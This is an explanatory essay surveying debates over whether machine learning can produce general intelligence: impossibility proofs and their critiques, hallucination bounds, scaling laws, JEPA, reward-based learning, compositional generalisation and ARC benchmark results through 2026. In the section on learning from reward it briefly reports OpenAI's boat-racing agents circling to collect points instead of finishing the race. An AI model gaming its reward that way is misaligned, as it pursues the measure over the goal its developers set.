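B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that would be humanlike in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours would be humanlike, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to produce such a program every time, and her probability of doing so can be tiny within the same limit. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

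They call the task AI-by-Learning and ask whether it is tractable, meaning that some method can complete it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Even when n is only 100, n² is 10,000, while an exponential function such as 2^n is about 10^30.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of random n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to decide which is true. Although the two cases are very different, a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly for decades. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has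 proved it.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If a perfect program existed, her method would find a program that beat chance. If none existed, every program would fail the test. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposedly impossible, so her fast method cannot exist.

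Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI resembling a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that any system built in the meantime is at best a "decoy". They expect rigorous testing to show that impressive systems are very unlike people. They argue that dividing the mind into separate abilities would not help, because if engineers could quickly learn and reassemble the parts, they would have a fast method for the whole.

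In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof establishes less than it claims. The examples in AI-by-Learning are supposed to come from human behaviour, while those in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there is no contradiction. The reduction works only if Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from every source that can be sampled quickly. Building a humanlike machine does not require that ability, and researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn.

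Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so the same steps would "prove" that a computer cannot learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks have done well since 2012, or even to separate bright images from dark ones, which only requires averaging the pixels. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle hard because it belongs to a hard family. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method when each condition involves only two variables. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about protein folding. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in general, but natural proteins belong to a small and highly structured set, and DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict many of them well.

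Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data and face a stricter standard than Dr Ingenia. Those concessions make her task easier, but requiring her method to cope with every source of examples makes it harder, possibly by much more, so the result is not a lower bound.

According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij herself imply that the restriction to sources a computer can sample quickly is important. The restriction excludes some sources but still admits the output of ciphers, and strings that no person would produce. A defender could point out that human behaviour includes unlearnable parts, since people can carry out a cipher with pen and paper. But another person without the key could not predict the output either, and nobody counts that as a gap in human intelligence. In a later preprint for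 psychologists, van Rooij and Guest again call current systems decoys and cite the 2024 proof, but this does not repair the reduction.

Language models also seem to meet the low standard that Dr Ingenia was supposed to fail. There are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 letters and spaces, and almost none of them would sensibly continue a given half-sentence, yet language models produce sensible continuations nearly every time. This observation is compatible with the proof, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer. But a proof about growth does not establish whether the difficulty becomes prohibitive at the lengths people deal with.

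Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, their appearance on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. This is suggestive, but evolution had billions of years and did not have to match a target set in advance, so we can infer little from its success about how hard it is to learn from examples. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Somebody might yet prove that it isn't, but the proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for learners whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour, as the bias of some networks suits photographs.

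### Must language models make mistakes?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model, however well trained, must sometimes produce falsehoods. They number the models and the questions, then define a "truth" whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, whose answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and every later question. A computer can calculate this truth by running the models, so it is a computable function that none of them matches.

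The construction applies to any machine that answers questions, learned or hand-written, and to people too if human thought is computable. It also counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the defined truth is something else. As with the mushrooms, the difficulty comes from allowing any function to be the right answer. The proof gives no reason to think the invented truth resembles medicine or history, and it does not show how often a model would be wrong about either.

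Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a bound that does produce figures. They relate writing to the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this task by accepting those whose probability is above a threshold. If the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, its rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task, minus correction terms. Such a model therefore cannot write reliably about matters where it cannot tell true statements from false ones.

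Birthdays are a clear case, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next birthday mentioned belongs to someone whose birthday hasn't appeared before is about 2,000/10,000, or 20%. The model can only guess these birthdays, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If questions follow the same frequencies as the text, a model that always answers will get roughly 20% of them wrong, even if it remembers everything it read.

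The figure changes if the model may abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered from a fixed table of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, so errors in their sense are not inevitable. But the program would be of little use outside its table. A system that is both broad and reliable has to recognise which of its answers are guesses.

Kalai and colleagues think that common tests discourage abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and abstentions earn nothing, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 75%, an error loses three points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6, so abstaining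 scores better.

A person who had read the same 10,000 mentions would know no more about the missing birthdays. People make mistakes too, so general intelligence does not require avoiding all errors. Machines could still make more mistakes than people, or be worse at noticing when they are guessing, but only comparing the two could establish that.

### The limits of the proofs

Together, the theorems rule out a learner with no inductive bias that could quickly learn any computable pattern and then answer every question correctly, but no person is such a learner either. They do not establish whether the problems people actually face have enough structure for a machine to learn them with a feasible amount of data and computing power. Guerzhoy finds that many informal arguments against language models, including Pearl's, reduce to claims about what a system can learn from a feasible amount of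 data. He also expects any demonstration of a system with human-level language to come before a formal proof that such a system is possible.

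## The case that learning is enough

If no theorem rules out a general learning machine, the case for one has to rest on how well learning has worked so far and a reason to expect that success to continue. People who make this case disagree about what machines should learn from. Some expect larger versions of today's language models, trained on text and then on tasks with checkable answers, to become generally intelligent. Others think language models are the wrong kind of learner and want to train neural networks on video or through trial and error.

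### The Bitter Lesson

Believers in scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw the same sequence repeatedly. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes their program. In chess, Deep Blue relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players know. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

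Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method designed around this year's computers soon has to compete with methods that can use much faster machines. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so programmers should build in only the means of discovering them.

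This history is good evidence about which methods win at a given task, but weaker evidence about generality. Deep Blue, one of Sutton's main examples, is also the standard example of narrow competence. The winning methods also relied on built-in assumptions. Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. That is an inductive bias, so his lesson favours weak assumptions over detailed ones rather than no assumptions.

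### What the scaling law predicts

Sutton did not say how much a given amount of extra computation would buy. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, offered a formula for language models, which they fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on limited text.

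The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average. A perfect predictor would give it 18%. Multiplying both the parameters and the data by ten, which takes about a hundred times as much computation, would lower the loss to 1.81, or about 16%. Each further reduction of the same size takes more computation than the last, but under the formula the loss keeps falling toward E as parameters and data grow.

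Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and found that the original fit didn't match them. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded an exponent too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected fit changes Chinchilla's loss only slightly, to about 1.97, but it also raises E to 1.82. This shrinks the gap between Chinchilla and a perfect predictor from about 0.25 to 0.16, leaving about a third less to gain from scale.

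Long-range forecasts are even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for parameter values that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, but some of it would remain with a perfect optimiser, because the data are not enough to determine which curve is right.

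The formula may also be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits existing runs well but predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in computation grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that cut the error by a factor of 3.9 on 112 high-compute runs left out of the fitting. The finding that loss falls as models and data grow still stands, but nobody can say with much confidence what another thousandfold increase would achieve.

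The supply of text is another difficulty. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computation, according to one method in the 2022 paper. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has estimated that a large model is trained on roughly 30 trillion words.

### From prediction to general ability

Even a perfect scaling law would give only a model's average prediction error. Supporters of scale must also assume that a model with low enough error will be able to do most of what people can do, which the law does not imply.

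The usual argument for the premise is that predicting text well requires knowing about whatever produced it. Suppose the training data contain many lines such as "417 × 286 = 119,262". There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model that memorised the products would use much of its capacity and still fail on any pair missing from the data. A model that learned a procedure for multiplying could predict them all with far fewer parameters. Since text is about nearly everything, the argument goes, a model continually trained to predict it better will learn procedures for nearly everything.

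Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, calls language an "AGI-complete" task for this reason. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated. Adam Brown, a physicist and Google DeepMind researcher, draws a comparison with evolution. Natural selection produced eyes and brains using a very simple criterion, the number of surviving offspring. In a debate with LeCun summarised by The Decoder, Brown argued that minimising prediction error could be just as productive, and said he saw no sign of saturation.

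However, training favors a procedure only to the extent that it lowers the loss. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a hard multiplication. A model that guesses these digits at random has a loss of about 2.3 on each, since −ln(1/10) ≈ 2.3. Learning to multiply perfectly would lower its average loss by 0.0000023, far too little to notice on a scaling curve. Training may never find a procedure that lowers the loss so little. A large gain in ability could also produce only a tiny drop in loss.

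Chinchilla illustrates how loosely loss and ability are connected. It used about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but much less training data. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.05 more than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher. Chinchilla's makers could have used the formula to predict the difference in loss, but not the difference in exam scores. So far, lower loss has usually come with broader ability, and that record is the main support for the premise.

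Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes the case less dependent on loss, because it trains abilities directly. If a model solves a programming or mathematics problem once in a hundred tries, a thousand tries will yield about ten successes for training to reinforce. The model then succeeds more often and can move on to harder problems. This uses computation to improve the model without new human text, as Sutton recommends. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits the method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

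The method has two obvious weaknesses. A model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, and many things that people do well, such as calming an angry customer or choosing a research topic, have no automatic checker. For the method to produce general intelligence, either developers must find ways to check most kinds of work, or the skills that models learn on checkable tasks must carry over to the rest.

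### Claims that general intelligence has arrived

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. The four are academics at the University of California San Diego who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

Much of their case is that general intelligence shouldn't require things no human can do. Johnson explains in an account for the university that they ask for breadth across many domains and competence within each, but not for perfection, mastery of every task, or a humanlike way of working. To the objection that models state falsehoods, they reply that people have false memories, and to the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through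 text and synthetic speech. The four sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty, as they think we do when judging one another. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. They hold that models have reached the first two tiers and that hardly any human reaches the third.

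This reply is strong against anyone who asks machines for more than people can do, but weaker against the complaint that models with frozen parameters cannot retain what they learn. A defender could point out that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent, but amnesia makes it very hard to learn a new job. A person who lacks one ability may reasonably still count as intelligent, but a system could lack several at once.

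Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote one of the replies that *Nature* published. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that the case relies on tests, which developers can train for, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody credits pigeons with flexible reasoning about people. They also cite a comparison of humans and language models as judges of news sources. The verdicts often agreed, but when there was little evidence, the humans tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident ratings. This is a good reason to expect models to fail where people would not, but it does not show that a process unlike the human one can't be general.

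Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and argues that the known mechanism that generates a model's text is enough to explain its behaviour, and that a claim of general intelligence would need evidence of behaviour the mechanism can't fully account for. Nothing whose workings were understood could pass this test, including a human brain. The argument also overstates how well the mechanism is understood. Engineers know that a model repeatedly predicts the next token, but in most cases they cannot say how it arrives at the prediction. Bergen commented that researchers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they had succeeded.

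At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, he argued that a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same software that people use. Asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he avoided a direct answer and said that AGI was not a sharp, measurable threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no such claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes.

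Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Brockman welcomed this and added that people might date the new era to "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. That objection is fair to Huang but only partly fair to Brockman, who pointed to Astra's breadth across science and office work. This breadth is evidence of generality, but it falls well short of showing that Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's Charter.

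### Predicting in an abstract space

LeCun has argued for years that no amount of scaling will bring language models to human-level intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes his view that they have succeeded "because language is easy". A language model can give a probability to every entry in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite. Video has no comparable list, since even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions. LeCun concludes that a machine can't represent a distribution over everything that might happen next.

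This is too strong as a claim of impossibility. There are also far too many possible pages of text to list, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. LeCun's argument about wasted effort is better. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree, with 10,000 pixels of fluttering leaves. If each leaf pixel contributes an unavoidable error of 1, and getting the ball wrong adds 50, then a network that has learned nothing about the ball has only 0.5% more error than one that predicts it perfectly, so training will mostly be spent on the leaves.

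His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses the list for the present frame to predict the list for a later one. The training error is the distance between the predicted list and the encoder's list for the later frame, so neither network has to reproduce pixels. In the example, a good encoder might describe the present frame as (3, 2), for a ball at position 3 that moves 2 units per frame. The predictor adds the speed to the position and returns (5, 2), which exactly matches the encoder's list for the next frame. Training does not reward the encoder for describing the leaves, because including them would only make its lists harder to predict.

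An encoder that described every frame as (0, 0) would also make prediction perfect, but its descriptions would carry no information about the frames. Designers therefore have to prevent this collapse, for instance by penalising the encoder if its descriptions of different frames vary too little. How well a JEPA works depends on whether the method they choose keeps the details that will matter later.

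If the predictor also receives a proposed action, the system can plan. It predicts the result of each candidate action and carries out the one whose result best matches a goal. This requires answering Pearl's second kind of question, about what an action would bring about, and LeCun says he cannot imagine a capable agent that can't do so. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of such a system, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. That is encouraging, but simulating actions before taking them has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks, which is a long way from general planning.

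LeCun also argues from the amount of data. Reading the text used to train a large language model would take a person half a million years, while a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes. He estimates this at 10^14 bytes, assuming 20 megabytes per second, though at that rate 16,000 waking hours would come to about 10^15. The child learns that objects fall and that things still exist when hidden, whereas no robot can yet clear a dinner table. The comparison suggests that video contains information that text lacks. But children who are blind from birth become intelligent adults, so vision can't be essential. Touch and movement may matter more, or people may start with a better inductive bias.

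### Learning from reward

Sutton does not champion language models either. *The Bitter Lesson* ends by asking for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the internet contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

*Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 article by David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues, proposed that an agent that keeps getting better at maximising reward in a rich environment would develop the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food needs to see nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deceive rivals. On this view, nobody has to design perception, memory or social skill separately, because each helps the agent collect reward. In a 2025 essay on the "era of experience", Silver and Sutton argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits. They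 expected future agents to learn from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on effects in the world, such as a lower heart rate or a better exam result, rather than on a person's opinion of an answer.

Their best evidence comes from games. AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017, beat the strongest conventional chess program without studying any human games, and the same algorithm mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. What it learned about chess was useless for Go, so only the method was general. Games suit this method unusually well, because a computer can easily play them millions of times and the rules define the reward exactly.

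Outside games, experience is slow and expensive to collect. Waymo's self-driving system has driven over 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, while a teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. The teenager has also had some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, which narrows the gap, but general intelligence will still need much more efficient learning than Waymo's. Rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. OpenAI trained agents to race boats in a video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the boats went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing. The proposal that reward is enough leaves largely open how long learning would take and who would write the reward. In 2026 Silver raised over a billion dollars for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea.

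### One or two missing ideas

Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis stand between these camps. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose 2012 work helped make the case for scale, now calls 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" that has given way to another age of research, "just with big computers". Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. At Davos in January 2026 he listed what current systems lacked: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He sets a high standard, wanting a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists.

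LeCun, Silver, Sutton, Sutskever and Hassabis all criticise the idea that bigger language models are enough, but none of them criticises machine learning itself. JEPA and AlphaZero both consist of trained neural networks, so if either approach produced general intelligence, learning would have been enough. A sceptic therefore can't cite LeCun's objections to language models as objections to learned models in general.

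Most people who doubt that learning alone is enough want to combine it with explicit symbols. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that has small holes however tightly it is woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a symbolic procedure that can revise its own concepts. In an early demonstration, its system proposed a lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing when asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet. Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, produced something similar when Transformer's staff gave it the same problem.

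### What the surveys asked

Early in 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question covered only current approaches, not machine learning as a whole, though people often cite the figure as a verdict against machine learning. LeCun and Silver could both answer "very unlikely" while building their companies around learned models, and so could somebody who thought that language models needed only a better memory. The answers also predate most of the progress from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

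In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of past predictions, in 2047. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Much of the gap between these dates and Brockman's "AGI era" comes from that definition. The question did not specify how AGI would come about, so a forecaster who said 2050 might have had in mind a larger language model, a descendant of JEPA, or a method nobody has invented yet.

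## How learning systems do on unfamiliar problems

Much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive, or whether it already has, is about how well learned models perform on problems unlike those in their training. Since the 1980s, sceptics have predicted that they would perform badly, arguing that a neural network only interpolates. On this view, it answers well when a new case lies among cases it has seen, but fails when familiar parts appear in a new combination.

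### The argument from new combinations

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They thought the mind builds thoughts from parts according to rules, so anyone who can build one of these thoughts can also build the other. A network could learn to understand both sentences, but nothing in its design guarantees that learning one will enable it to understand the other.

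Gary Marcus, who made a similar argument against modern networks in 2018, has long used a simpler example. A network learns to copy strings of four binary digits, but every string in its training data ends in 0. A person who has seen 0110 copied as 0110 and 1010 as 1010 will expect 1111 to give 1111. A simple network returns 1110, because the last digit of every correct answer in training was 0. The examples fit "copy every digit" and "copy three digits, then write 0" equally well, so the person and the network differ in their inductive bias. The strongest version of the sceptics' claim is that no amount of training will give a network the human bias towards rules that work for any input.

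To test this claim, researchers need problems that combine familiar parts in ways absent from the training data, and they must give the network no more help than an untrained person gets. If networks then succeed about as often as people, the claim is false. High scores on published problems can't refute it, because the training data may have included the same combinations. Refuting the claim wouldn't show that any network has general intelligence, but it would remove an important reason for thinking that none could have it.

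### Familiar words in new commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, built a test called SCAN from about 20,000 commands in a miniature language, each paired with a sequence of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. They first trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands. The best network got more than 99% of the rest right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and many other commands using the other verbs. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. A person who learns a new adjective can immediately use it in countless sentences, and Lake and Baroni suspected that the networks' weakness at this helps explain why they need so much data.

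The result depended partly on the test and partly on the network. Loula and colleagues (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, used words that the networks had met in many contexts and held out combinations such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably but failed where they had to extract a systematic rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results on the jump commands from a network that separates the two. Convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, though *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

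In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a long series of invented languages, each with its own vocabulary and grammar. For each language, the network received a few example phrases and then had to interpret new combinations of the same words. On an unfamiliar language, it was as accurate as human volunteers, who were right about 80% of the time, and it made similar mistakes. The same method almost eliminated errors on SCAN's jump commands, but it still failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than any in training.

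The 2023 result refutes the strongest form of the sceptics' claim, because a standard network acquired something like the human bias through training alone. But Lake and Baroni had designed the training to exercise that skill, so it remained unclear whether ordinary training on text would have the same effect. SCAN can't settle this for language models, because they have already read "jump" in many sentences.

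### Altered sums and longer puzzles

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, tested language models on variants of 100 school arithmetic problems with different names and numbers. Most models lost some accuracy, although GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy further, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Schoolchildren also tend to use every number in a problem, so a comparison with humans would have made the result more informative.

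In *The Illusion of Thinking*, another Apple team (Shojaee et al., 2025) varied the difficulty of puzzles instead of their wording. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The team compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with ordinary counterparts. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles and used less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both types solved none of the hardest ones. The team concluded that reasoning delays this failure but doesn't remove the underlying limitation.

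*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, objects that the tests did not distinguish failures of reasoning from limits on how much the models could write. A fifteen-disk tower takes 32,767 moves, and listing them all would exceed the maximum length of the models' answers. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring program counted the models' answers to them as failures. Even a solver that rarely errs is also likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long solution. One that gets 99.9% of its moves right will complete a ten-disk tower without a mistake about 36% of the time, and a fifteen-disk tower practically never.

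These objections make the collapse poor evidence of a fundamental limit, but they don't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, yet failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such crossings may be scarce on the web, and a sceptic would expect a model to fail on unfamiliar problems like these.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

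Chollet's ARC series tries to make every problem unfamiliar. As Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains, each puzzle in the first two editions gives two to six examples of an unknown rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. A very easy puzzle of this kind could look like this, with letters for colours, dots for empty cells and slashes between rows:

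| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · / · · B / · · · | · · · / · · · / R · B |
| Example 2 | · G · / · · · / R · · | · · · / · · · / R G · |
| Test | B · · / R · · / · · G | ? |

Both examples fit the rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row", but in the test grid two coloured cells share a column and can't both go there. A person sees objects that fall and pile up, and answers · · · / B · · / R · G, but the next puzzle has a different rule.

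Scores on the second edition, ARC-AGI-2, rose quickly. In December 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model at 37.6%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% with added software for refining its answers. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%. ARC Prize also runs a contest for programs that work offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

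A high score on these grids does not require broad ability. Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data, in a little over four hours on one chip. By the company's own figures, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Large models may also have trained on ARC data. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, mentions models that used ARC's colour codes correctly without being given them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles becomes vulnerable once developers expand their training data to target it.

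### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple video games. The solver sees the screen and a few numbered actions, but isn't told what the actions do, what the rules are or how to win. In a game called cd82, one action rotates a container and another pours paint. The solver has to discover that the goal is to reproduce a small picture in the corner, and that it must turn the container the right way before dipping it.

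ARC-AGI-3's scoring rewards learning from few attempts. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1. An AI that finishes a level in 100 actions when a person takes 10 therefore scores 1%. People solved every game, while the best model at launch scored 0.37%.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they did so badly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified which action rotated the container by the fourth step and which one poured paint by the sixth, but never combined them. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout because the two looked loosely alike. Both mistakes closely fit the sceptics' account, since Opus 4.7 failed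 to combine what it had worked out and GPT-5.5 fell back on a familiar pattern.

Scores then rose within months. In the table below, the figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and those at the end come from Faisal's report on ARC Prize's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | – |
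| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | – |

### One model, two scores

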